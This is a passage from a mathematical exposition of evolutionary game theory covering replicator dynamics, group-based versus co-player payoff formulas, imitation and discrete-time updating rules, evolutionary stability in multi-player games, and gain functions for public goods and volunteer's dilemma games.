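Setting these equal gives $3x^2 - x - 1 = 0$, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is $x = (1+\sqrt{13})/6$, or about 0.77. In a population with that many Hawks, a Hawk actually earns −0.30 on average and a Dove earns 0.23, so the share of Hawks would fall. The formula overstates the payoff to Hawks, who do badly against each other, and understates the payoff to Doves, who do well together.

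In the auction with three bidders, the error affects a game whose payoffs are nearly linear, where even the bloc shortcut worked well.

| Shares of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 | Formula | Payoff to 0.3 | Payoff to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | Co-player | 42.53 | 39.34 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | Group-based | 39.87 | 39.73 |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | Co-player | 41.06 | 38.59 |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | Group-based | 38.61 | 38.96 |

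At the first set of shares, the lead of 0.3 almost disappears, and at the second, the order reverses.

The group-based formula can also produce rest points in a game that has none. If everybody bids either 0.3 or 0.5, a bidder at 0.3 earns more than a bidder at 0.5 against every possible pair of co-players. The share of players bidding 0.3 therefore grows from any starting point until nobody bids 0.5. Under the group-based formula, that share grows to 100% only if it starts above about 40%, and from a lower start it ends at about 2%.

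### Rare strategies

The formulas nearly agree when a strategy's share is close to 0 or 1. If few individuals use strategy i, a group that contains one of them almost never contains a second, so averaging over groups is nearly the same as averaging over users. The two denominators, $1-(1-x_i)^n$ and $nx_i$, are then also close. If almost everybody uses i, nearly every group consists entirely of i players, and both formulas give approximately the payoff in such a group.

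To test whether a rare strategy can invade a population that uses a single other strategy, we compare these two payoffs. In the Hawk-Dove game, both formulas give 2 to a rare Hawk among Doves, who earn 1, and 0 to a rare Dove among Hawks, who earn −1, so each strategy can invade the other. In the auction, the false rest points don't change which bid can invade at either end of the range. A bid of 0.3 can invade a population that bids 0.5, but 0.5 can't invade a population that bids 0.3.

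The agreement is less useful if the rare and common strategies earn the same in the limit. Suppose A earns 2 against A, B earns 1 against A, and both earn nothing against B. A rare A player among B players has no immediate advantage, so the outcome depends on her few meetings with other A players. When A's share is x, the correct payoffs are 2x for A and x for B, so A spreads. The group-based formula gives 2x/(2 − x) for A and 2x/(1 + x) for B, which puts B ahead whenever x is below one half.

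The test can also give the wrong answer if the established population is a mixture, because the formula then misstates what the residents earn. At the true equilibrium of the Hawk-Dove game, Hawks and Doves earn 0.5 each, so a third strategy that earned 0.3 against either could not invade. At the false equilibrium, the group-based formula gives Hawks and Doves only 0.13 each, so the third strategy would appear to invade.

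### Wolves, marines and trained agents

Zhang and colleagues also compared the formulas on agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards by trial and error. In their Wolfpack game, two wolves chase a sheep that moves at random. A wolf that catches the sheep earns a reward, and if the other wolf is close by, both earn a bonus. Wolves trained with a high bonus learned to wait for their partner, which the researchers call cooperating. Wolves trained with a low bonus learned to rush at the sheep, which they call defecting. Repeated simulations gave these average payoffs, with the first wolf's payoff listed first:

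| | Wolf 2 cooperates | Wolf 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf 1 cooperates | 1.32, 1.34 | 0.82, 1.53 |
| Wolf 1 defects | 1.53, 0.81 | 0.74, 0.72 |

As in Hawk-Dove, each wolf does best by choosing the opposite of what the other does. Zhang and colleagues treat the wolves as members of two separate populations. The correct payoffs give a mixed equilibrium in which 32% of the first population and 28% of the second cooperate. This equilibrium is unstable, and the populations move towards a state in which one population cooperates and the other defects.

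*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* splits a game with two roles into two "counterpart games", one for each player's payoffs. In each, a single population plays against itself. Zhang and colleagues applied this method, with the group-based formula, to the wolves and found an equilibrium at about 7% cooperation for each wolf. They concluded that the older method wrongly predicts competition between the wolves, whereas at least one wolf cooperated in the simulations.

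The payoffs in the table support only part of this conclusion. The group-based formula moves the mixed equilibrium from (0.32, 0.28) to (0.07, 0.07). But if the wolves still belong to two separate populations, the equilibrium is unstable under both formulas, and both lead to one wolf cooperating and the other defecting. The mixed state attracts nearby populations only in the counterpart games, where it does so even with the correct payoffs. The formula therefore explains the low level of cooperation at the equilibrium, but the equilibrium appears stable because two populations were replaced with one. The theorem behind the counterpart method links the equilibria of the games but does not cover their stability.

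Their other experiment used the video game *StarCraft II*, with two marines from one population and an enemy creature called a zergling from another. A focal marine has one co-player from its own population and one opponent from the other. The probability of a group is therefore the product of two multinomial probabilities, one for each population. The marines could behave alike or divide the work, with one luring the zergling away while the other shot at it. The zergling could attack anywhere on the map or only inside its own territory. From every starting point, the populations moved towards marines that divide the work and a zergling that attacks everywhere.

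This outcome does not depend on the choice of formula. Against the zergling that attacks everywhere, a marine trained to divide the work earns at least 68.2, and a marine trained to behave like its partner earns at most 52.7. Against the other zergling, the corresponding figures are 93.4 and 70.4. Any weighted averages of these payoffs would rank the marines' strategies in the same order.

### Does a larger table remove the error?

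In *Bounds and dynamics for empirical game theoretic analysis*, an extended version of *A Generalised Method*, Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2020) defend the group-based formula by interpreting the count table differently. They treat the individuals in a row as a small model of an infinite population, and argue that the approximation improves as the row includes more individuals. They say the method is not intended for simple payoff matrices, although it reproduces the matrices' expected payoffs with enough individuals.

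The survey by Wellman and colleagues gives the group-based formula as an alternative to the co-player formula for infinite populations, and illustrates the approximation with the same Prisoner's Dilemma. It lists payoffs for small populations in which each individual plays a randomly drawn opponent. In one version, the opponent is always somebody else. In the other, sampling is "with replacement", so an individual can also draw herself. When half the infinite population cooperates, the group-based formula applied to these tables gives the following values.

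| Individuals per row | Cooperators, without replacement | Defectors, without replacement | Cooperators, with replacement | Defectors, with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 3.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| 6 | 1.23 | 3.36 | 1.52 | 2.97 |
| 10 | 1.33 | 3.22 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| Correct value | 1.50 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 3.00 |

The values improve in a larger sample because the proportion of cooperators varies less from row to row, so weighting the rows by their number of users makes less difference.

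This defence works when the modeller can choose the size of a row. In the auction, a row's size is the number of bidders, and adding bidders changes the game. Three bidders at 0.3 earn 51.5 each, while five earn 37.6. The group-based formula should therefore not replace the co-player formula when the table describes single plays of an n-player game.

The error can also matter in a game with many players. Suppose groups of ten play a public goods game in which a contribution costs 1 and adds 15 to a pot that all ten share equally. A contributor gets 1.5 back from her own contribution, so contributing raises her payoff by 0.5 whatever the others do. When half the population contributes, contributors earn 7.25 on average and free riders earn 6.75. The group-based formula reverses this ranking, giving 6.51 for contributors and 7.49 for free riders.

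With ten players, almost every group contains both contributors and free riders, so the group-based formula compares their payoffs across nearly the same set of groups. Within any such mixed group, free riders earn 1 more than contributors because they avoid the cost of contributing. This comparison leaves out the effect of a player's own choice on the pot. A contributor's group has, on average, one more contributor than a free rider's group, which adds 1.5 to her payoff. Under the correct formula, contributing spreads from any starting point until everybody does it, but under the group-based formula, the share of contributors settles at about 7% unless it starts above about 93%.

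## How the replicator equation turns payoffs into changing shares

The replicator equation, $\dot{x}_i = x_i(\pi_i - \bar\pi)$, follows from simple assumptions about how individuals reproduce or copy one another.

### Reproduction

Let $z_i$ be the number of individuals who use strategy i, and suppose that offspring use the same strategy as their parents. If the payoff $\pi_i$ is the growth rate per head, then $\dot z_i = z_i\pi_i$, and the whole population grows at the average rate $\bar\pi$. The share $x_i$ is $z_i$ divided by the population size. Since the growth rate of a ratio is the growth rate of the numerator minus that of the denominator, $\dot x_i/x_i = \pi_i - \bar\pi$.

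In the auction with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the expected payoffs found earlier give the rates of change

$$0.5(42.53-38.37)\approx 2.08,\qquad 0.3(39.34-38.37)\approx 0.29,\qquad 0.2(26.50-38.37)\approx -2.37 .$$

The gains and losses in share cancel out. The rates look large because the payoffs are large, so one unit of time is a long period in this game. Over a hundredth of a unit, the share of players bidding 0.3 rises from 50% to about 52%.

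Some biologists use a version that Maynard Smith introduced, in which the right-hand side is divided by $\bar\pi$. Sandholm notes that with a single population and positive payoffs, the population still passes through the same states in the same order, only at a different speed.

### Imitation

In models of imitation, the population stays the same size and people switch strategies. Suppose that from time to time an individual looks at a randomly chosen member of the population. If the other person's strategy earns more, she copies it with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. This rule is called pairwise proportional imitation. Users of j switch to i at the rate $x_jx_i[\pi_i-\pi_j]_+$, where the brackets with a plus sign mean that a negative difference counts as zero. Subtracting the flow in the other direction gives

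$$\dot x_i = x_i\sum_j x_j\big([\pi_i-\pi_j]_+-[\pi_j-\pi_i]_+\big) = x_i\sum_j x_j(\pi_i-\pi_j) = x_i(\pi_i-\bar\pi).$$

In the auction, bidders switch from bidding 0.7 to bidding 0.3 at a rate of 1.60, from 0.7 to 0.5 at 0.77, and from 0.5 to 0.3 at 0.48. The share bidding 0.5 therefore gains 0.77 and loses 0.48, which is the net increase of 0.29 found above.

Two other rules lead to the same equation (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022, *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*). In one, the chance of copying another person rises linearly with that person's payoff, regardless of the imitator's own. In the other, it falls linearly with the imitator's own payoff. Under both rules, people keep switching between equally good strategies, but the flows in the two directions cancel.

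These derivations assume that people compare expected payoffs. In practice, someone may see only what another person earned in one game, which depends on that person's co-players. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) shows that proportional imitation still leads to the replicator equation in this case, for both pairs and larger groups. If an A player earned $f_A$ and a B player earned $f_B$, the chance that B copies A minus the chance that A copies B is proportional to $f_A-f_B$, whichever player earned more. The average of $f_A-f_B$ is $\pi_A-\pi_B$, the difference in expected payoffs.

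The argument fails if the chance of copying is not linear in the payoff difference. Fontanari's example is the Fermi rule, a popular S-shaped function under which people sometimes copy somebody who earned less. If people compared expected payoffs, such a rule would still move a two-strategy population toward the better strategy, but at a different speed. When they compare the results of single games, it can move the population toward the worse one.

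In the simplest example, people copy anyone who earned more than they did, however small the difference. Loginov (2019), in *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics*, applies this rule to a two-player game in which A earns 10 against A and nothing against B, while B always earns 3. When 40% of the population uses A, the average payoff is 4 for A and 3 for B. But 60% of A players earn nothing, so more people switch from A to B than from B to A, and A's share falls despite its higher average payoff.

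The same thing can happen to the neighbours with the fallen tree. When a quarter of the population helps, helping has an expected payoff of 0.31 and staying at home 0.19, so helping spreads under the replicator equation. But a random helper earns more than a random non-helper from a different group only 41% of the time, so helping would decline under Loginov's rule.

### Changes in discrete steps

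Many populations change in steps, such as once per generation, and computers also have to solve the equation in steps. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compare three updating rules. If δ is the length of a step, the new share of strategy i is

$$\frac{x_i(1+\delta\pi_i)}{1+\delta\bar\pi}\ \text{(growth)},\qquad x_i+\delta x_i(\pi_i-\bar\pi)\ \text{(imitation)},\qquad \frac{x_ie^{\delta\pi_i}}{\sum_j x_je^{\delta\pi_j}}\ \text{(exponential weights)}.$$

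The growth and imitation rules are discrete-time versions of the processes described above. The exponential-weights rule comes from machine learning, where an algorithm keeps a running total of each strategy's payoffs and gives more weight to strategies with higher totals. As the step length δ shrinks to zero, all three rules approach the replicator equation. With longer steps they differ, as a single step from the auction's starting shares shows.

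| Step length | Rule | Share bidding 0.3 | Share bidding 0.5 | Share bidding 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Growth | 51.5% | 30.2% | 18.3% |
| 0.01 | Imitation | 52.1% | 30.3% | 17.6% |
| 0.01 | Exponential weights | 52.0% | 30.2% | 17.7% |
| 0.1 | Growth | 54.3% | 30.6% | 15.1% |
| 0.1 | Imitation | 70.8% | 32.9% | −3.7% |
| 0.1 | Exponential weights | 65.9% | 28.8% | 5.3% |

The share becomes negative because the step size δ is too large. The imitation rule multiplies each share by $1+\delta(\pi_i-\bar\pi)$, and at this state that factor is negative for the bid of 0.7 if δ is above about 0.084. Wellman and colleagues use this rule to search for equilibria, with δ as a learning rate.

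Shares change least under the growth rule because it divides by $1+\delta\bar\pi$. Adding the same amount to every payoff would slow the change further under this rule but would not affect the other two.

Long steps can also prevent a population from settling. In the Hawk-Dove game above, the replicator equation leads to 50% Hawks from any mixed starting point. Under the imitation rule, the population also settles there if δ is at most 4. With longer steps it overshoots. If δ = 5, for example, the share of Hawks can alternate between about 28% and 72%.

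Falniowski and Mertikopoulos studied games of this type, with the payoffs shifted so that none is negative. They found that the growth rule leads to the mixed equilibrium for any step length. Under exponential weights, long enough steps produce chaos unless the equilibrium is exactly half and half, in which case the population alternates between two states. Chaos here means that populations with different starting shares repeatedly come very close together and then move apart. They proved that the imitation rule produces chaos if the equilibrium share is between about 44% and 56%. If that share is below a third or above two thirds, the population settles down for every step length that keeps the shares between 0 and 1.

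Only the product of the step length and the payoffs matters in the imitation rule, so larger payoffs have the same effect as longer steps. Vilone, Robledo and Sánchez (2011), in *Chaos and unpredictability in evolutionary dynamics in discrete time*, fixed the step length at 1 and varied the payoffs of a two-player game. They set the payoff to 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. When the other two payoffs were in the ranges most researchers study, the population always settled at a rest point. Cycles and chaos appeared only with larger payoffs.

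### Which changes are possible

In continuous time, the shares always sum to 1, because the rates of change sum to $\bar\pi-\bar\pi=0$. They also can't become negative. Integrating the growth rate of a share gives

$$x_i(t)=x_i(0)\exp\left(\int_0^t(\pi_i-\bar\pi)\,ds\right),$$

where the exponential is always positive. The population therefore stays in the simplex. A strategy that is absent at the start remains absent, and one that is present never disappears completely in a finite time, although its share may approach zero.

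Under the replicator equation, a strategy that nobody uses stays unused because nobody can inherit or copy it. In other models, people can discover strategies for themselves. Sandholm describes the Smith dynamic, in which a person picks a strategy at random from the full list and switches to it with a probability proportional to the gain. A good strategy can enter the population this way even if nobody was using it.

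The replicator equation depends only on differences between payoffs. Adding the same amount to every $\pi_i$ raises $\bar\pi$ by that amount, so the rates stay the same. The amount may depend on the co-players' strategies. If every strategy earns an extra 5 whenever both co-players help, each expected payoff rises by 5 times the probability of meeting two helpers, and the differences do not change. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, use the two-player version of this fact, in which adding a constant to a column of the payoff matrix has no effect on the dynamics. Multiplying all payoffs by a positive constant changes only how fast the shares change.

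Payoff differences also determine how the ratio of two shares changes:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x_i}{x_j}=\pi_i-\pi_j .$$

Suppose i earns less than j at every population state. Since payoffs are continuous and the simplex includes its boundary, the payoff gap is always at least some positive number g. The ratio $x_i/x_j$ then shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-gt}$, so if j is present at the start, the share of i tends to zero. This happens to any strictly dominated strategy, meaning one that earns less than another pure strategy against every possible set of co-players.

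In the auction, bidding 0.7 earns at least 6 less than bidding 0.3 against the same co-players. The ratio of the 0.7 bidders' share to the 0.3 bidders' share therefore falls from 0.4 to below 0.001 within one unit of time. The share of 0.5 bidders grows at first, but once bids of 0.7 are rare enough, bidding 0.5 always earns less than bidding 0.3, so it disappears too.

In groups of three or more, a strategy can disappear even if it is sometimes the best reply. Suppose that helping to clear the fallen tree costs 2 instead of 1. A neighbour still gains 1 by helping if exactly one of the others helps, but loses 2 otherwise. The probability that exactly one of the others helps is at most one half, so helping lowers her expected payoff by at least 0.5 at every population state.

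Dominated strategies can survive under other rules. Mertikopoulos and Viossat study people who look at several others before deciding whom to copy. Suppose someone sees two A players and one B player, and picks one of the two strategies to consider, each with equal probability. She considers B with probability one half, although only a third of the people she saw use it, so the rule favours rare strategies. If A and B always earn the same and people decide by looking only at the payoff of the strategy they are considering, the population moves towards an equal split. Reducing B's payoff slightly makes B strictly dominated, but its share then settles near one half instead of falling to zero.

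Rules that compare the two payoffs can also preserve a dominated strategy, but only in games where the population keeps cycling. Rules that favour rare strategies do this even without imitation. Sandholm's example is a Rock-Paper-Scissors game with a fourth strategy that always earns 0.1 less than Scissors. Under the Smith dynamic, the fourth strategy keeps a substantial share of the population.

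### Rest points, equilibria and stability

At a rest point, all strategies in use earn the same payoff, but an unused strategy might earn more. A symmetric Nash equilibrium is a state at which no individual could gain by switching, so $\pi_i(x)\le\bar\pi(x)$ for every strategy i, including unused ones. Since $\bar\pi$ is an average over the strategies in use, each of these must earn $\bar\pi$, so every symmetric Nash equilibrium is a rest point.

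A rest point is stable if a population that starts close enough to it stays close. It is asymptotically stable if the population also returns to it. A stable rest point must be a Nash equilibrium, because if some unused strategy earned more than the mean, a few individuals using it would multiply and move the population away from the rest point. If a population starts with every strategy present and settles at some state, that state is also a Nash equilibrium, because a strategy that earned more than the mean there would be growing, and its share could not approach zero.

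A Nash equilibrium is strict if every other strategy would earn less. Only a population with a single strategy can be a strict equilibrium, because all strategies in an equilibrium mixture earn the same. At nearby states that single strategy still earns more than any other, so its share grows back to 1, and the equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

Hofbauer and Sigmund present these results for pairs as the "folk theorem of evolutionary game theory" and note that none of the implications holds in reverse. Bukowski and Miękisz show in *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* that the main implications carry over to groups of n. The following examples, one of them a three-player game, show where the reverse implications fail.

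| A state may be | without being | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A rest point | A Nash equilibrium | Everybody cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A defector would earn more, but there are no defectors to reproduce or copy. |
| A Nash equilibrium | Stable, or the end of a path that starts with all strategies present | Everybody uses B in a game where A earns 2 and B earns 1 against A, and both earn nothing against B. A spreads from any positive share. |
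| The end of a path that starts with all strategies present | Stable | Half the neighbours help when helping costs 1.5. Helping earns less at every other mixture, so its share falls to one half from above, but keeps falling from below. |
| Stable | Asymptotically stable | Each strategy has a third of the population in Rock-Paper-Scissors with equal gains and losses. A disturbed population circles this state forever. |
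| Asymptotically stable | A strict Nash equilibrium | Half the population plays Hawk in the Hawk-Dove game. Hawks and Doves earn the same. |

### Evolutionary stability in groups of n

In a two-player game, a strategy is evolutionarily stable (an ESS) if residents, who use it, do at least as well against other residents as any mutant does. If a mutant ties with them, residents must also do better against mutants than the mutants do against each other.

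Let $u(y,z)=\sum_i y_i\pi_i(z)$ be the expected payoff to an individual who plays the mixed strategy y when each co-player's strategy comes from the state z. Suppose that residents play p and a fraction ε of the population are mutants who play y. The population state is then $w=(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon y$. In the definition that Bukowski and Miękisz use, p is an ESS if there is a threshold below which

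$$u(p,w)>u(y,w)$$

for every positive ε and every mutant strategy y other than p. The same threshold must work for all mutants.

A group of n may contain several mutants. Let $D_j$ be the payoff to a resident minus the payoff to a mutant when exactly j of the n − 1 co-players are mutants. The residents' expected advantage is

$$u(p,w)-u(y,w)=\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{j}\varepsilon^j(1-\varepsilon)^{n-1-j}D_j .$$

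When mutants are rare, groups with few of them are much more common than groups with many. The sign of the sum therefore depends on the first nonzero $D_j$, which must be positive for the residents to resist the mutants. With two players, $D_0$ and $D_1$ give the usual two conditions, but a game with n players may require up to n comparisons.

For example, suppose a joint project succeeds only if all three members of a group take part. Taking part is free, and success is worth 1 to each member. In a population where nobody takes part, a mutant who does earns the same as a resident if at most one of her two co-players is a mutant. If both are mutants, she earns 1, while a resident in her place would earn nothing. The mutant does better in the only case where the payoffs differ, so staying out is not an ESS.

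### Why an ESS is asymptotically stable

Bukowski and Miękisz show that p is an ESS exactly when $u(p,x)>u(x,x)$ for every state x close to p, other than p itself. In other words, an individual who played p would earn more than the mean payoff at any nearby state. To see how this makes p asymptotically stable, consider the product

$$V(x)=\prod_i x_i^{p_i},$$

which reaches its maximum over the simplex at x = p and nowhere else. Under the replicator equation,

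$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln V=\sum_i p_i\frac{\dot x_i}{x_i}=\sum_i p_i(\pi_i-\bar\pi)=u(p,x)-u(x,x).$$

This is positive near p, so V keeps rising and the population approaches p. Hofbauer and Sigmund use this function for pairwise games. It also works for larger groups, because the calculation holds however $\pi_i$ depends on the state. Palm proved the result for n players.

An asymptotically stable state is not always an ESS. Rock-Paper-Scissors gives an example when a win earns 4 for Rock or Scissors but 1 for Paper, a loss earns −2, and a draw earns 0. The rest point is 14/27 Rock, 8/27 Paper and 5/27 Scissors. By a criterion that Hofbauer and Sigmund give, the population converges to this point from every state in which all three strategies are present, because the product of the three winning payoffs, 16, exceeds the product of the three losses, 8 in absolute value. Mutants who play Rock with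 probability 22/27 and Scissors with probability 5/27 earn the same against residents playing the rest-point mixture as the residents do. Against mutants, however, a mutant earns 0.30 and a resident 0.21, so the mixture is not an ESS.

This can't happen in a game with two strategies. Bukowski and Miękisz show that in such games, for any group size, a state is an ESS exactly when it is asymptotically stable. A mixed state is an ESS if A earns more than B when A's share is slightly lower, and less when A's share is slightly higher. With the original cost of 1, helping and staying at home earn the same when about 21% or 79% of the neighbours help, and of these two states only the upper one is an ESS.

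In a two-player game, an ESS that mixes all the strategies attracts the population from any start where they are all present. This need not happen with three players. If fewer than 21% of the neighbours help at the start, helping dies out, because a population where everybody stays at home is also an ESS. Bukowski and Miękisz construct a four-player game with two mixed ESSs, at shares of 25% and 75%.

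### When the mean payoff rises

Selection favours strategies that earn more than the mean, but this does not always raise the mean itself. It does so in common-payoff games, where all members of a group always receive the same payoff. Let $v(j_1,\ldots,j_n)$ be this payoff when the members use strategies $j_1$ to $j_n$. The mean payoff is

$$\bar\pi(x)=\sum_{j_1,\ldots,j_n}x_{j_1}\cdots x_{j_n}\,v(j_1,\ldots,j_n).$$

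If we differentiate with respect to $x_i$, treating the shares as independent variables, each of the n places in the group contributes one term. In that term, the player in the chosen place uses i and the other n − 1 are random, so the term equals $\pi_i$. The derivative is therefore $n\pi_i$, and

$$\frac{d\bar\pi}{dt}=\sum_i n\pi_i\,x_i(\pi_i-\bar\pi)=n\sum_i x_i(\pi_i-\bar\pi)^2 .$$

The last step holds because the rates of change sum to zero. The mean payoff therefore rises at a rate equal to n times the variance of the expected payoffs, and it stops rising only at a rest point.

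Suppose the three neighbours divide all costs and benefits equally. With zero, one, two or three helpers, each neighbour gets 0, −1/3, 7/3 or 2, respectively. When half the population helps, the expected payoff is 1.58 for helpers and 0.42 for the others. The mean of these expected payoffs across the population is 1 and their variance is 0.34. The mean payoff rises at three times the variance, a rate of 1.02.

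The mean payoff need not reach its highest possible value. If fewer than about 6% of players help at the start, helping still dies out. When helpers are rare, a helper is usually the only one in her group, and a lone helper lowers the whole group's payoff. The mean payoff therefore rises from slightly below zero to zero as helpers disappear. If more players help at the start, the share of helpers approaches 94%.

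Bukowski and Miękisz also prove that in common-payoff games with any number of strategies, every asymptotically stable state is an ESS. The mean payoff has a local maximum at such a state p, so it falls if all n players move slightly away from p in the same direction. If one player stays at p while the others move, fewer players contribute to the change, and the loss is smaller. A player who stays at p therefore earns more than the mean at the nearby state, which is the condition for an ESS.

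In other games, a strategy can spread while making everybody worse off. The general formula for the change in the mean is

$$\frac{d\bar\pi}{dt}=\operatorname{Var}(\pi)+\sum_i x_i\dot\pi_i ,$$

where Var(π) is the variance of the expected payoffs. The variance measures the gain from shifting the population towards better-paid strategies. The sum measures how this shift changes what each strategy earns.

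Suppose that in the earlier public goods game with groups of ten, a contribution still costs 1 but adds only 5 to the pot instead of 15. A contributor gets only 0.5 back from her own contribution, so contributors always earn 0.5 less than free riders. When half the population contributes, the mean payoff is 2. The variance in payoffs raises the mean at a rate of 0.0625, but everyone receives less from the pot as contributors disappear, which lowers the mean at a rate of 0.5625. Overall, the mean falls at a rate of 0.5. It continues to fall towards zero, although everybody would earn 4 if all contributed.

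In any game with two strategies, we can still find a quantity that always rises, because we can adjust the payoffs to get a common-payoff game with the same replicator equation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, we subtract 3 from both payoffs against a cooperator, which leaves the payoff difference between the strategies unchanged. Two cooperators now get −1 each, two defectors get 1 each, and both players in a mixed pair get 0. With a share x of cooperators, the mean adjusted payoff is 1 − 2x, which rises as cooperation disappears, while the mean original payoff, 1 + x, falls.

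## Games with two strategies

With two strategies, the replicator equation depends only on x, the share of A players, and on the difference between the two expected payoffs:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)\,g(x),\qquad g(x)=\pi_A(x)-\pi_B(x).$$

The function g(x) is called the gain function in the literature and is unrelated to the group-based averages $g_i$ above. Strategy A spreads where g is positive and declines where g is negative. An interior rest point is a mixed state where g is zero, and it is stable if g changes from positive to negative as x increases.

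Both expected payoffs use the same binomial probabilities, so we can subtract the payoffs before averaging:

$$g(x)=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k}x^k(1-x)^{n-1-k}\,d_k,\qquad d_k=a_k-b_k.$$

The gain from switching, $d_k$, is the extra payoff a focal player gets by playing A instead of B when exactly $k$ co-players play A. For the three neighbours with the fallen tree, the gains from helping are $d_0=-1$, $d_1=2$ and $d_2=-1$. Averaged over randomly sampled groups, the gain is $g(x)=-6x^2+6x-1$, which is zero at the two rest points found earlier, 21% and 79%.

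With three players, finding the zeros of g only requires solving a quadratic. In groups of six or more, g can have degree five or higher, and no general formula gives its zeros. Researchers used to study such games one at a time, with long calculations or numerical methods. Peña and colleagues showed that the signs of the gains are often enough to find the number of rest points and their stability.

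### From the signs of the gains to the rest points

A polynomial written as a binomial average of a list of numbers is in Bernstein form. Sergei Bernstein introduced such polynomials in 1912 to prove a theorem about approximating continuous functions, and engineers now use them to design curves on computers because each curve follows the shape of its list. The curve starts at the first number and ends at the last, so $g(0)=d_0$ and $g(1)=d_{n-1}$. If the numbers rise along the list, the curve rises too.

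The curve also can't cross zero more often than the list changes sign. To see why, divide g by $(1-x)^{n-1}$ and let $z=x/(1-x)$ be the ratio of A players to B players:

$$\frac{g(x)}{(1-x)^{n-1}}=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k}d_k\,z^k .$$

As x goes from 0 to 1, z takes every positive value once. The interior rest points therefore correspond to the positive roots of a polynomial in z whose coefficients have the same signs as the gains. By Descartes' rule of signs, the number of positive roots equals the number of sign changes in the coefficients or is smaller by an even number. Zero coefficients are ignored when counting sign changes, and a double root counts as two roots.

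The results of Peña and colleagues for up to two sign changes are as follows.

| Signs of the gains, from $d_0$ to $d_{n-1}$ | Interior rest points | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All negative | None | B takes over |
| All positive | None | A takes over |
| Negative, then positive | One, unstable | A or B takes over, depending on the start |
| Positive, then negative | One, stable | A and B coexist |
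| Negative, positive, negative | Two if g is positive somewhere, the upper one stable | B takes over from a low start; otherwise A and B coexist |
| Positive, negative, positive | Two if g is negative somewhere, the lower one stable | A takes over from a high start; otherwise A and B coexist |

The first four rows show the outcomes possible in two-player games. A game with many players has the same possible outcomes if its gains change sign at most once.

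With two sign changes, the signs alone don't determine whether any interior rest points exist. If helping to clear the road costs c instead of 1, the neighbours' gain function is $g(x)=6x(1-x)-c$. Its maximum, 1.5 − c, occurs when half the population helps. The gains have the same signs at costs of 1, 1.5 and 2, but the number of interior rest points differs. There are two at a cost of 1, they merge into one at 1.5, and there are none at 2.

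The peak is easiest to find when the gains themselves rise to a single peak and then fall. Let $\Delta_k=d_{k+1}-d_k$ be the step from one gain to the next. The slope of the gain function is

$$g'(x)=(n-1)\sum_{k=0}^{n-2}\Delta_k\binom{n-2}{k}x^k(1-x)^{n-2-k},$$

which is again in Bernstein form. The steps $\Delta_k$ change sign once, so g also has a single peak, and we only need to check whether g is positive there.

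With three or more sign changes, the signs give less information. If there are three and the first gain is positive, neither A nor B can take over completely, and there are one or two stable mixtures, depending on the sizes of the gains.

### Reaching the maximum number of rest points

Since g has degree at most n − 1, a game with two strategies has at most n − 1 interior rest points, unless g is zero everywhere. Stable and unstable points alternate, so Gokhale and Traulsen give the maximum number of stable points as n/2 for even n and (n − 1)/2 for odd n.

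To have n − 1 separate rest points, a game needs gains that change sign at every step, from $d_0$ to $d_1$, from $d_1$ to $d_2$, and so on. But such gains don't guarantee that many rest points, as the neighbours' game with a cost of 2 shows. Two four-player games show the same thing with three sign changes:

| Gains $d_0, d_1, d_2, d_3$ | Interior rest points |
|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | One, at 50% |
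| 9, −13, 13, −9 | Three, at 25%, 50% and 75% |

In the first game, the gain function is $(1-2x)^3$. When a third of the population plays A, a focal player most often meets exactly one A player, in which case she would do better with B. But this happens only 44% of the time, and the other cases together slightly outweigh it, so A still spreads. In the second game, the loss of 13 is large enough to reverse the direction of selection. A gain from switching causes its own change of direction only if it outweighs the gains on either side of it.

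### The linear public goods game

In the linear public goods game, each contributor pays c into the shared pot, which grows by a factor r before all n members divide it equally. A contributor gets back rc/n from her own payment whatever the others do, so every gain from switching is the same:

$$d_k=c\left(\frac{r}{n}-1\right).$$

The gain function equals this constant. If r is below n, contributing earns less than not contributing at every population state and dies out from any start. If r is also above 1, this makes everyone worse off, as in the earlier example with groups of ten. If r is above n, contributing takes over. If r equals n, every state is a rest point.

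The effect of group size depends on what else changes. If r stays at 4, contributing takes over in groups of three but dies out in groups of five, because the larger group leaves a contributor with a smaller part of her own contribution. If r grows in proportion to n, so that each contribution is worth the same amount to every member, group size has no effect on the gain function. (The outcome can also change if people may refuse to play, but refusal is a third strategy.)

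For other public goods, let $u_j$ be the benefit to each member when j members contribute. When k others contribute, the gain from contributing is $d_k=u_{k+1}-u_k-c$, the extra benefit minus the cost. With diminishing returns, the gains fall as k rises, so they can change sign only from positive to negative, and any interior rest point is stable. With increasing returns, the gains rise with k, so they can change sign only from negative to positive, and any interior rest point is unstable. Uzi Motro proved these results in 1991 without the theory of Bernstein polynomials. Many real benefits may be S-shaped, with increasing returns at first and diminishing returns later. The gains then rise before they fall, so there can be two interior rest points.

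### The volunteer's dilemma

In the volunteer's dilemma, which Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, one volunteer is enough to provide a benefit b to everybody in the group. Volunteering costs c, which is less than b. A focal player gains b − c by volunteering if nobody else does, and loses c otherwise. The gains change sign once, from positive to negative, so there is exactly one interior rest point and it is stable. The gain function is

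$$g(x)=b(1-x)^{n-1}-c .$$

Here $(1-x)^{n-1}$ is the probability that none of the co-players volunteers. In that case the focal player is pivotal, meaning that her choice decides whether the group gets the benefit. At the stable share $x^*$, the probability of being pivotal equals the ratio of cost to benefit:

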